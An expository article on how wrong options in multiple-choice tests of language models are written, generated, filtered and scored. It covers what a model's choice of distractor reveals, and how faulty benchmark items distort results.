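# Plausible wrong options in multiple-choice tests of language models

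## How a multiple-choice question works and how a language model answers it

A multiple-choice question sets a problem and offers a short list of answers, one of which counts as correct. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914, and the first attempt at mass use to the US Army's intelligence tests of 1917. The format then spread to schools, college admissions and driving tests because it could be scored automatically. It has since become a standard way to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a computer can mark thousands of answers without anyone having to judge written prose.

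The result is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. When the model is wrong, which option it picks may also show how it went wrong. It may have guessed, misread the question, or taken the option that best suits the topic. This last explanation is a hypothesis with serious alternatives. The question may be faulty, the model may favour whichever option is listed first, or it may have chosen by eliminating the others.

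### The parts of an item

Test-writers call a multiple-choice question an *item*. The *stem* is the question part, including any passage that goes with it. The *options* are the answers to choose from. The *key* is the option the test counts as correct, and every other option is a *distractor*.

Distractors can be plausible and even partly right. The *Item-Writing Guide* (2021) from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops examinations for American doctors, gives a sample item about a man with spreading weakness in his limbs. According to the guide, experts would agree that Guillain-Barré syndrome is the most likely diagnosis and that the other four are somewhat likely. The key is then the best answer on a scale of likelihood, rather than the only correct one.

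Someone who picks at random among k options gets 1/k of the items right on average. This *chance baseline* is 25 per cent with four options. On 100 four-option items, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is √(100 × ¼ × ¾), or about 4.3 items, so 29 right answers are no evidence of knowledge. Some evaluators rescale scores to account for the baseline. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula that subtracts the baseline b from the score y, divides by 1 − b, and sets negative results to zero. A raw score of 70 per cent on four-option items becomes 60 per cent.

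Random picking is unlikely to produce a score far below the baseline, so a model that scores that low must be drawn towards particular wrong options.

The figure 1/k also assumes that a guesser has no reason to avoid any option. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* points out that a student with no knowledge of the subject can often rule out implausible options and guess among the rest. If the student rules out one wrong option of four, the real baseline is 1/3 rather than 1/4.

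A test-writer wants distractors that attract people who lack the knowledge. Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia. With Sydney and Melbourne as distractors, the people who choose Canberra will mostly be those who know the answer, but if the distractors are Paris and Toronto, almost anyone can work it out. The American Board of Internal Medicine tells its question-writers that incorrect answers "should look correct to the less knowledgeable candidate", and its *Question-Writing Guidelines* (2025) suggest common misconceptions, outdated beliefs and commonly confused ideas as material.

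If distractors reflect particular mistakes, then a test-taker's choice of distractor carries information. Chiu, Köhn and Wang argue in *Plausible and Proper Multiple-Choice Items for Diagnostic Classification* (2025) that scoring the key as 1 and every other option as 0, as accuracy does, discards this information. In *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* (2025), Segado, Adair and colleagues give the example of a physics question about a skydiver, where one distractor might reflect a misunderstanding of acceleration and another a misunderstanding of air resistance. Two students who miss the question may need different lessons.

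Two sample items in the NBME guide show what is lost when only accuracy is reported. In both, 34 per cent of test-takers choose the key, and the key separates strong students from weak ones equally well. On one item, the wrong answers are spread out, with 22, 17 and 22 per cent of test-takers choosing three of the distractors, which is often a sign of guessing. On the other, 32 per cent of all test-takers and 44 per cent of the top quarter choose the same distractor, and the guide recommends having an expert check whether it is a second correct answer.

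### The nurse, the patient and the wound

An invented item shows how much, and how little, one wrong answer can reveal:

> The patient that the nurse visited bandaged the wound. Who bandaged the wound?
>
> A. patient  B. nurse  C. surgeon  D. window

The sentence has one clause inside another, which linguists call centre embedding. The outer clause is *The patient bandaged the wound*. The words *that the nurse visited* only identify which patient. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, write the pattern as $NP_1\ [\text{that}\ NP_2\ V_2]\ V_1$, where NP stands for a noun phrase and V for a verb, so the first noun is the subject of the last verb. The patient therefore did the bandaging, although we would expect a nurse to do it, and "patient" is the key.

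"Nurse" is a coherent misreading, meaning an interpretation that makes sense in itself but is not what the text says. Nurses bandage wounds, so a model that relied on what usually happens would choose this option. But "nurse" is also the nearest noun before "bandaged". In simpler English sentences, nearness is enough to match a verb with its subject, as *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) explains, whereas centre embedding puts a second subject noun between them. A model would therefore also answer "nurse" if it had no information about hospitals but habitually picked the nearest noun, or if it simply tended to answer B.

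Swapping the two people helps to separate these. In *The nurse that the patient visited bandaged the wound*, the key is "nurse". The two items form a *matched pair*: the structure is the same and only the plausibility of the content differs. A model that follows the grammar answers "patient" to the original and "nurse" to the swapped version. A model that goes by the usual course of events answers "nurse" both times, and a model that takes the nearest noun gets both wrong. (A model that always takes the first noun gets both right without any parsing, so correct answers need checking too. *The patient visited the nurse that bandaged the wound* would catch it.)

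*Surgeon* fits the topic but does not appear in the sentence. Choosing it would suggest that the model had answered a different question, perhaps who generally treats wounds. The same choice can also be recorded when the model writes the wrong letter for its answer. If a model writes "C, the patient", a marking program that checks only the letter records "surgeon". *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes such mismatches between the letter and the named answer as one kind of invalid reply.

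"Window" is a filler option, because "who" already rules it out. A model that picks it has probably guessed, or has a habit of choosing the last option, or has produced something that the marking program misread. ABIM would have the question-writer delete it, since nonsense distractors weaken an examination. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed, 2009) counts a distractor as non-functioning when fewer than 5 per cent of examinees choose it. But an obviously wrong option is useful for diagnosing a model's errors. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026), a method for building tests about proverbs, puts a proverb from an unrelated theme into each item as a low-plausibility control. A model that guesses blindly picks "window" as often as "nurse". If a model keeps picking "nurse" and almost never picks "window", blind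 guessing is a poor explanation, though several others remain possible.

Researchers cannot infer any of this from a single answer. They need to test the model on many items, vary the order of the options, and calculate error shares, which are the proportions of the model's wrong answers that fall on each distractor or type of distractor.

### What semantic fit is

*Semantic fit* is how well an option matches the topic, associations and usual course of events that the stem suggests, whether or not the option is correct. It comes in degrees and depends on more than one factor. For example, "patient", "nurse" and "surgeon" all suit a scene with a wound in it, but "nurse" and "surgeon" are better fits for the person doing the bandaging.

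An option can fit a question without being the correct answer. "Nurse" fits both the original item and the swapped version, but it is correct only in the swapped version. A model that strongly favors options that fit will therefore score well on any test whose correct answers happen to be the plausible options, as they are in most tests.

Grammatical correctness is also separate from fit. *The window bandaged the wound* is grammatical, but its words fit together very badly. Madhusudan and colleagues use this difference in sentences such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", which is grammatical but describes strange events.

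An option can fit the stem without sharing any words with it. In the nurse-and-patient item, "surgeon" fits well but doesn't appear in the stem, so a model that merely preferred words from the stem would choose between "patient" and "nurse" and never pick "surgeon". Examiners call the opposite case, where part of the stem's wording reappears in an option, a "clang clue". In an example from NBME, a patient describes the world as "unreal" and the key is "derealization", so a candidate who knows no psychiatry can find the answer by matching the letters r-e-a-l.

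If fit is measured by the probability that the model itself gives to an option, the finding that the model prefers options that fit is circular and adds almost no information. Fit has to be measured another way, such as by people's ratings of how plausible each option is, or by a deliberate swap of the kind described above.

### Three ways of getting an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Testers commonly use one of three procedures to turn these probabilities into an answer to a multiple-choice question.

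**Letter scoring.** The prompt contains the stem and all the options with their letters, and ends with "Answer:". The tester compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token and takes the highest:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(c \mid \text{stem, options, “Answer:”})$$

A language model can choose a letter in one run, but to answer the question it has to connect each letter with the option beside it. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call this ability symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. A model without it still produces a most probable letter, and the output doesn't show that the letter is meaningless.

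**Text-likelihood scoring**, which much of the literature calls cloze scoring, leaves the options out of the prompt. The tester takes the stem x, appends the words of one option, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Then the tester does the same for the next option. For option i, with tokens $a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,m_i}$, the sum and the per-token average are

$$\ell_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log P(a_{i,j} \mid x, a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,j-1}), \qquad s_i = \frac{\ell_i}{m_i}$$

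The option with the highest score is the model's answer. The reason for averaging is that a log-probability is never above zero, so every extra token can only lower the sum, and the raw sum may often pick the shortest option, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) explains. A softmax turns the scores of the k options into positive numbers that add up to one:

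$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{r=1}^{k} e^{s_r}}$$

With made-up log-probabilities for the invented item, the arithmetic runs like this:

| Option | Log-probabilities of its two tokens | Average | After softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| the nurse | −0.7, −1.1 | −0.9 | 49% |
| the patient | −0.7, −2.1 | −1.4 | 29% |
| the surgeon | −0.7, −2.9 | −1.8 | 20% |
| the window | −0.7, −7.3 | −4.0 | 2% |

The 49 per cent is a normalised score, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) call such figures in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, not the model's probability that the nurse did it. Applying the softmax to the sums instead of the averages gives "the nurse" 65 per cent from the same model output.

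With averaging, adding a predictable word to an option can raise its score. If the third option becomes "the surgeon on duty", the two new tokens might have log-probabilities of −3.0 and −0.2, because "duty" is easy to predict after "surgeon on". The sum then falls from −3.6 to −6.8, but the average rises from −1.8 to −1.7. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, lists two alternatives: dividing by the number of characters, and subtracting the log-probability that the same words would have after "Answer:" with no question before it. The subtraction corrects for wording that is common everywhere, but it does not remove semantic fit, the part of an option's probability that depends on what the stem is about.

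**Written reasoning followed by a letter.** The prompt again contains the stem and all the options, but the model writes free text, often several paragraphs, and ends with its choice. A program then searches the text for a phrase such as "The answer is B", or a second language model reads the text and extracts the answer. Molfese and colleagues note that this stage can go wrong when the reasoning supports one option and the last line gives another, when the model refuses, or when the text hits its length limit before any letter appears. Testers often have no choice of method, because the companies behind closed models do not usually expose the probabilities that the other two procedures need. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore scores open-weight models by likelihood and closed ones from their written answers.

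Letter scoring and written reasoning both put the whole list of options in front of the model, so it can compare them. Text-likelihood scoring does not. The model processes "the nurse" without any sign that "the patient" was available, and the comparison takes place afterwards, in the tester's arithmetic. (A hybrid that Qian and colleagues describe lists the options without letters and then scores their full text, which allows comparison and needs no symbol binding.)

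This difference determines which explanations of an error are possible. Under text-likelihood scoring, the model never sees a list of options, so it cannot have picked "nurse" because it came second or because the other three looked worse. It may well have picked "nurse" because the phrase is more likely text. Robinson and colleagues warn that the method confuses how probable some words are as an answer with how probable they are as ordinary language. Under letter scoring, the model could have chosen an option for its position or by eliminating the others. Some items also make little sense without the list. "None of the above" refers to nothing, and a stem like "Which of the following is true?" gives the model no hint of what the options are about. Text-likelihood scoring works best on items, such as the nurse-and-patient one, that follow what examiners call the cover-the-options rule, under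 which a reader should be able to answer from the stem alone.

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Ordinary models can also write a few steps when prompted, but a reasoning model does so by default and at much greater length. Some systems let the user switch this mode on or off. Testers take the model's answer letter from the finished text. Before choosing that letter, the model may have worked out the problem from the stem, compared the options, or both.

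## How wrong options are written, generated and selected

In the nurse-and-patient item, each wrong option matches a particular mistake because someone wrote it that way. Many benchmark distractors have other sources, such as a language model, a classifier that picks them from a thousand candidates, or the answers to other questions. When a distractor doesn't match a particular mistake, researchers can learn little from a model's choice of it.

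### Writing from known mistakes

Teachers can build a distractor from a correct solution and an error they have seen students make. *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* (Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) breaks this into steps: solve the problem, describe a common error, work through the solution with that error, and use the result as a wrong option. One of the paper's examples is ⅓ ÷ ½. The correct method is to invert the divisor and multiply, which gives ⅓ × 2 = ⅔. A student who forgets to invert calculates ⅓ × ½ = ⅙, so ⅙ becomes a distractor.

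This method produces a wrong answer along with an explanation for why someone might choose it. If a test-taker picks ⅙, the most likely explanation is that they forgot to invert the divisor, although someone who misread the division sign as a multiplication sign would pick it too. A quicker method is to make a superficial change to the correct answer, such as offering −4/3 when the answer is 4/3, but a student's choice of that option is little evidence of how they reasoned.

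An error can also lead to more than one wrong answer. Zengaffinen and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 solve 429 school mathematics problems while making a specified error. They checked the answers by hand and found 92 per cent consistent with the error. However, only 62 per cent matched the distractors that experts had written for the same error.

Outside mathematics, a wrong option can be based on a type of faulty inference. *Programming with Data* (2026), which describes a way to make training data from raw text, gives a language model a list of five such types: reversed causality, a missing precondition, steps in the wrong order, a principle applied too broadly, and a correct outcome with the wrong explanation. The prompt also requires distractors to resemble the key in length, style and structure, so that test-takers can't use these features to identify the key. An evaluator could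 use such items to count how often a model reverses cause and effect, provided that each distractor contains the type of error it is labeled with.

### Adversarial filtering

People who write wrong answers tend to leave stylistic traces, and a classifier can learn to find the key from those traces alone. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced *adversarial filtering* to remove these traces. Each of its 113,000 items gives a video caption and the beginning of the next one, and the test-taker chooses how the second caption continues. After "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the key is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one distractor is "smiles with someone as the music plays".

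The procedure runs as follows:

1. A small language model writes 1,023 different endings for each context.
2. The program assigns nine of them to the context as provisional distractors.
3. It splits the dataset at random into 80 and 20 per cent, and trains a classifier on the larger part to distinguish real endings from generated ones.
4. In the smaller part, it looks for easy distractors, which are those that the classifier scores below the real ending. It replaces two of them per context with unused candidates that the classifier scores higher.
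5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with a new split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

If $x_i^+$ is the real ending for context i, $x_{i,j}^-$ a generated one, $A_i$ the current set of distractors and f the classifier's score, the easy distractors are

$$A_i^{\text{easy}} = \{\, j \in A_i : f(x_i^+) > f(x_{i,j}^-) \,\}$$

The classifier combined four simple models, which used features such as length, predictability and word choice. Zellers and colleagues chose these to remove giveaways of style while leaving differences of meaning. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60 per cent to near chance. Crowd workers then compared the real ending with five surviving distractors, and the researchers threw out any that the workers called gibberish.

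People answered 88 per cent of the finished items correctly, and the best models of the time fewer than 60 per cent. BERT, a larger language model that Google released soon afterwards, reached 86 per cent. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) removed the context and trained BERT on the endings alone, and it still scored 74.8 per cent. So the filter had removed the traces that its own four models could detect, but BERT was using others. When they ran the filter again with BERT as the classifier, accuracy on the old endings never dropped below roughly 75 per cent, but on endings written by GPT, a better generator, it dropped below 30 per cent.

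HellaSwag used GPT to generate wrong endings and BERT to filter them, and added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. On WikiHow, filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35 per cent with one-sentence endings, 40 with two sentences and 50 with three, since a longer ending gives the generator more chances to make a detectable mistake. People notice those mistakes too, so HellaSwag used two-sentence endings. On the 70,000 finished items, people scored 95.6 per cent and BERT 47.3.

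The wrong endings in HellaSwag are not labeled by type of error. A generator wrote each one as a continuation of the context, so they are all on topic, and a preference for the right topic would not be enough to make a model choose one over the key. In one, for example, a driver should stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. Choosing a wrong ending does suggest that the model failed to distinguish a sequence of events that makes sense from one that merely sounds familiar. But the endings were also selected because one classifier could not reject them in 2019, and a newer model may find them easy to rule out by their style, as BERT did with SWAG.

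### Asking a language model for distractors

Researchers can now ask a language model directly for three distractors instead of selecting them from a thousand candidates. They usually give the model the question and its correct answer. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) uses a prompt that is little more than a request for n good distractors without explanations. It found that models from the Qwen family produced distractors more similar to one another's than other models did, which it attributes to shared training data. A benchmark whose distractors all come from one model may therefore cover a rather narrow range of possible mistakes.

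Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, compare generated distractors with randomly selected ones. For a question about which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment, the dataset's answer is Norway. Distractors drawn at random from the answers to other questions were "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6", while a Llama model generated Germany, Italy and Poland. They used both kinds to follow eight small models through training and compared the results with the models' free-text answers. On these trivia questions, the average correlation was 0.87 with generated distractors and 0.86 with random ones. Random distractors are therefore apparently good enough for tracking whether a model is improving. They are nearly useless for studying errors, because a model that avoids "Ballet" may know only that the answer is a country.

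Zengaffinen and colleagues examined 240 reasoning traces in which DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 generated distractors, coding them for eight activities such as describing an error, checking plausibility and choosing the final set. The models mostly worked as the teaching literature recommends. They produced a full solution before proposing any distractor in 92.5 per cent of DeepSeek's traces and 97.8 per cent of GLM's, and in about three-quarters of those cases they then departed from the solution at a specific step. Only about 3 per cent of samples relied on making surface changes to the correct answer. In 15 problems that the researchers read closely, DeepSeek considered an average of 12.6 possible student solutions before settling on three.

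When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, its sets included 52 per cent of the experts' distractors, compared with 34 per cent when it did not. The average number of correct answers wrongly included as distractors fell from 0.39 to 0.02 per problem.

The researchers attributed the remaining failures to two main causes. First, the models sometimes did not find the correct solution, which harmed the later steps that depended on it. Supplying the answer raised the match with the experts from 52 to 56 per cent, which the researchers report as a relative improvement of 8 per cent. Second, the models discarded good distractors, meaning wrong answers that followed from a plausible error. In 30 problems with poor results, they discarded about one of these per problem on average.

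The diagnosis of the first failure is based on a small difference. A prompt that forced the model through the recommended steps raised the match to 55 per cent, a gain the researchers treat as statistically insignificant. The measure is also strict, since a good distractor earns no credit if the experts did not write it.

### Selecting by student choice and by uncertainty

Many educational platforms record which wrong answers students pick, and these records can replace a writer's guesses about which ones are plausible. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025) used computing questions from a South Korean platform, each answered by hundreds of students.

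They first trained a *pairwise ranker*. Given a question, its correct answer and two distractors, it explains why each distractor might mislead students, then predicts which one more students would choose. On unseen questions it was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a sample of 60 pairs, two professors did only slightly better than the ranker, scoring 71.7 per cent to its 70 per cent.

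Next, GPT-4o wrote three new distractors for each question, and the ranker ranked them with the originals. The researchers used these rankings to train a generator by direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred item in a pair and less likely to produce the other. When 15 college students took a 40-question test, they chose this generator's distractors 86 times, GPT-3.5's 82 times and GPT-4o's 45 times. With so few students, the gap between 86 and 82 is too small to show a real difference, but the gap between 86 and 45 probably reflects one.

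A distractor that attracts students may not attract a language model. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found moderate correlations between the probabilities that models assign to distractors and the shares of students who chose them. Small models made more mistakes than large ones but resembled students about as closely. A model that picks a popular student error may therefore do so because of the same misconception or for a different reason.

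Other researchers measure the effect of distractors on models directly. Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, trained two Llama models on about 100,000 existing multiple-choice questions to write distractors from a question and its key. They then replaced the distractors in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and checked whether the new version behaved like the old one. One check was the *entropy* of a model's probabilities over the four letters:

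$$H(p) = -\sum_{i \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one letter and 2 when it spreads its probability evenly. The average entropy was similar for the original and replacement distractors. For Llama-3.3-70B on humanities questions, for example, it was 0.878 with the originals and 0.907 with the replacements. The ranking of 21 models, each tested with and without worked examples, also hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.99).

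Byun and Choi calculate entropy for finished sets of options, but D-GEN does not use it to choose between candidates. It would be a poor guide to the quality of a single distractor. If a model gives the key 50 per cent and one distractor the other 50, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives the key 70 per cent and each of three distractors 10, the entropy is higher, at about 1.36 bits, although no distractor comes close to the key. Entropy also does not show why a model is uncertain. On average, models scored about 5 percentage points lower on the new version of MMLU, and Byun and Choi conclude that it is slightly harder. The lower scores could mean that the new distractors are better, or that some of them are correct.

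### When a distractor is too good

A distractor has to be both plausible and wrong, and these requirements conflict. The easiest way to make an option more plausible is to make it more similar to the correct answer, and at some point a reasonable person could defend it as correct.

Automatic selection makes this worse. Take some invented figures for an adversarial filter. Of the generated candidates, 5 per cent happen to be acceptable answers. The classifier fails to reject half of these, but only 5 per cent of the others. The share of acceptable answers among the survivors is then

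$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 0.34$$

The filter has raised the share of bad distractors from one in twenty to one in three because it selects options that look like right answers.

After filtering, people could answer only 60 per cent of the HellaSwag items based on video captions. Zellers and colleagues had crowd workers rate the endings, replaced those that seemed realistic, and kept the contexts on which the workers agreed most. Human accuracy rose to 94 per cent, but BERT's rose as well, so part of the difficulty for BERT had come from endings that people also found reasonable. Later reviewers still found faulty items in the finished dataset. In SWAG, workers gave a "likely" rating to a third of the generated endings they saw. Such an ending could stay as a distractor as long as the worker did not rank it best, so the key is the most likely continuation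 but need not be the only sensible one.

Generated distractors have the same weakness, particularly where the correct answer depends on common sense. In one D-GEN item, a student forgot to do her assignment, and the test-taker has to choose a plausible effect. The key is "She made up an excuse." The distractors include "She got in trouble" and "She did not turn in her homework", which are at least as plausible. People rated whether D-GEN's distractors were clearly incorrect on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 5.00 for mathematics and 3.76 for commonsense reasoning.

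Negative questions, which ask for the *incorrect* statement, cause a related problem. Their distractors must be true, but Lee and colleagues found that language models have a strong tendency to write false ones, each of which is another right answer. Their generator must first determine whether the question needs true or false distractors, and it still produces some invalid ones.

*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, includes distractors that a person marked in advance as "partially valid" but that the test counts as wrong. Its designers correctly expected these to be the strongest distractors. When the testers scored options by likelihood, these distractors scored higher than the correct answer about two-thirds of the time. Giving a model zero for picking one greatly overstates its mistake.

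One way to control the problem is to reject distractors that are too similar to the key. Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025), in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, did this in a test of Quebec French idioms. GPT-4o-mini wrote nine false definitions for each idiom, and a program compared each with the true definition using three standard measures of text similarity:

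$$S = 0.470 \times \text{BERTScore} + 0.176 \times \text{ROUGE} + 0.353 \times \text{BLEU}$$

BERTScore compares representations of words in context, while ROUGE and BLEU count shared words and phrases. If the score S exceeded 0.45, the program rejected the definition and had GPT-4.1 generate another, with slightly more randomness each time. The researchers chose the weights and threshold by trial and error and checked the final distractors by hand.

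For an idiom that means "to be angry, furious", the program rejected "To be seized with great anger or fury", which scored 0.456, and accepted a definition about cooking a dish of boar meat, which scored 0.357. Both decisions are sensible, but the first was close enough that a definition with the same meaning and slightly fewer shared words would have passed.

The opposite error is possible too. Another true definition is "This expression means 'not at all'", and one candidate was "This expression means 'wait a minute'". They share most of their words but have unrelated meanings. The researchers list this candidate as accepted with a score of about 0.40, but their formula gives 0.50 when applied to the three component scores they report, which should have led to rejection. The threshold mostly measures wording, so people still have to check manually which candidates are wrong. *Beyond Fine-Tuning*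 (2026), which has language models reason before they write distractors, also reports that confirming the distractors are not valid answers remains hard.

### Expert-written and generated distractors in the same question

It is hard to tell from separate benchmarks whether people or models write more attractive distractors, because the questions also differ. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds in the same items. Its benchmark tests vision-language models, which process video and text, on short clips of young children interacting with other people. Some questions ask how one person responds to what another has just done. Each of these has a correct answer, one distractor written by an expert annotator, and two written by the model Qwen3-VL-32B. To write its distractors, Qwen3-VL-32B received five frames from the clip, the question,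 and human annotations that included the correct answer.

Seventeen models gave 15,012 answers to 896 such questions, and 7,645 were wrong. The models chose the expert's distractor in 22.1 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected if they had chosen evenly among the three distractors. The two generated distractors accounted for the other 77.9 per cent, an average of about 39 per cent each.

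Chance does not explain an 11-point gap. The same questions recur across models, so the 7,645 errors are not independent, but even 896 independent errors would give a standard error of only about 1.6 points.

Qwen models showed no sign of avoiding distractors from their own family. If they had avoided them, perhaps because they recognised them as wrong, they would have made a larger share of their errors on the expert's option than other models did. The share was 21.0 per cent for Qwen models and 22.9 per cent for the others. Huynh and colleagues add that other kinds of family bias remain possible.

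They also list limits of the comparison. It covers questions that mix the two kinds of distractor, so the results may not predict how a test with only one kind would behave. They did not establish that every distractor was wrong, and they did not count how many distractors reviewers rejected or revised. Some generated distractors may therefore have been defensible answers, but probably not most, because people correctly answered 94 per cent of a sample of 108 of these questions.

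Another possible explanation is that the annotator and the language model wrote in styles different enough for models to distinguish. Molmo2, one of the models tested, answered 52.4 per cent of these questions correctly without seeing any video, when guessing would give 25 per cent, so the wording of the questions and options must help it to some extent. The generated distractors are more attractive in this benchmark, but the result does not show that they are more plausible accounts of what happened in the clip.

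### Four, ten and a hundred options

Adding options lowers the average score from random guessing, from 25 per cent with four options to 10 per cent with ten. Byun and Choi mention that MMLU-Pro, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024 as a harder successor to MMLU, used GPT to make this increase from four options to ten.

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, gave models lists of 4 to 100 Korean sentences and asked them to find the only one with a spelling or spacing error. They used 30 sentences with errors and drew the distractors at random from a pool of correct sentences. At each list length, they tested each sentence with an error 1,000 times, with new distractors and a new order each time. With 100 options, random guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time.

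If a model either knew the answer or guessed blindly, the change would make little difference. Suppose it knows a share p of the answers. Its accuracy with N options is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{N}$$

For p = 0.6, that gives an accuracy of 70 per cent with four options, 64 with ten and just over 60 with a hundred. Accuracy actually fell far more, which means that the extra options were drawing models away from the key. At the other extreme, if each distractor had the same independent probability e of beating the key, accuracy would be $(1-e)^{N-1}$. The table compares Lee and Son's results with the predictions of both formulas, fitted to the four-option scores from the harder version of the test.

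| Model | 4 options | 100 options, if the model knows or guesses | 100 options, if each distractor competes independently | 100 options, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98% | 67% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96% | 41% | 71.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 85% | 2% | 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 90% | 8% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE-4.0 | 81.2% | 75% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

Every result falls between the two predictions. One likely reason is that the 30 errors differ in difficulty. A model may recognise some of them whatever else is on the list, but miss others as soon as the list gets longer.

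To test whether long prompts might also have caused the decline, Lee and Son added irrelevant text to the prompts without changing the options. For the two Gemini models and A.X-4.0, accuracy at 100 options varied by less than 14 percentage points across the different kinds of padding. HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy varied by 47 points on the easier version, so prompt length or unfamiliar text may explain part of that model's decline.

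Long lists therefore separate models that look almost equal with four options, but they do not make each wrong answer more informative. If the nurse-and-patient item gained six more options such as "pilot" and "bridge", the chance baseline would fall to 10 per cent, but a model that follows the usual course of events would still choose "nurse", and the new options would not correspond to any further misreading. Researchers would also need many more errors to estimate how often each distractor is chosen. If errors are spread evenly, each distractor receives 33 per cent of them with four options, 11 per cent with ten and 1 per cent with a hundred. Extra options add diagnostic information only if they represent further mistakes that models actually make, and a question may not have enough such mistakes to fill nine wrong options.

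The distractors in Lee and Son's test are interchangeable by design. All of them are correct sentences, so choosing one shows at most that the model misclassified a correct sentence as an error. The choice may instead reflect the option's position. In the harder version, which has a hundred options, HyperCLOVAX-Think gave 71 per cent of its answers from the first 20 positions, although the target was there only about a fifth of the time.

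## Faulty questions that make a sound choice look like an error

A model can answer a question sensibly and still be marked wrong because the question is faulty. If one question in ten has the wrong answer key, a model that always gives the true answer scores 90 per cent, and all its recorded errors come from faulty questions. A weaker model also makes many real errors, so faulty questions may account for a larger share of the recorded errors of better models.

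### Kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, cite an MMLU question that asks for a biotic factor (one involving living things) that could affect a population's growth. The key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, so the right answer, a sudden fall in the animals' food supply, counts as a distractor.

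Other items have two right answers. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an MMLU-Pro question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one distractor is "does not change".

Sometimes the stem doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. A CommonsenseQA item asks what Kramer's self-referential book might be about and offers a counter, a coffee table, a backpack and a bedside table. The key is the coffee table, because Kramer in *Seinfeld* writes a coffee-table book about coffee tables. Without this fact, the other furniture is just as good an answer. Software can also corrupt a sound item. In one MMLU question about rolling a three with a die, a spreadsheet program has turned the fractions into dates, so the key is now "6-Jan" instead of 1/6.

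Cues that give the key away have the opposite effect, since a model may get the mark without knowing the answer. In one question, "this item" belongs in a recycling bin, and the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. The singular "item" rules out the plates, and the can is the only option related to drink. Cues can also cause errors. A model that tends to pick the longest option will be wrong whenever that option is a distractor, and a researcher may then think the model was drawn to the option's content rather than its length.

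### When people prefer a distractor to the key

Commonsense questions can have a subtler fault, where the key is a possible answer but people find a distractor more plausible. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened in 125 questions from CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and 125 from Social IQa, which asks about social situations and has three. Five people rated each of the 1,000 options from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Nobody rated more than one option from the same question, so raters judged each option without comparing it with the others.

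In 22.4 per cent of the items from each benchmark, the option with the highest average rating was not the one marked correct. In one such item, Ash passes a test on the second attempt, and the question is how Ash will feel. "Proud" was not marked correct, although it averaged 4.8, compared with 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished".

The researchers read all 56 of these items and found a visible problem in almost every one, most often ambiguity or options that did not suit the question. One item asks what a person needs to do if their captain dies at sea, and the options include crossing the street and having a party.

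The key may be right even when its rating is low, because each option received only five ratings and the raters agreed only moderately. When people saw the whole item with its options side by side, their most popular choice still matched the key on about 70 per cent of the flagged items, compared with more than 92 per cent of the others. The nine language models that Palta and colleagues tested did worse. On Social IQa, their average accuracy was 54 per cent on flagged items and 84 per cent on the rest, and on CommonsenseQA it was 63 and 83 per cent. Since people did better on the same flagged items, some of the models' errors on them are probably real.

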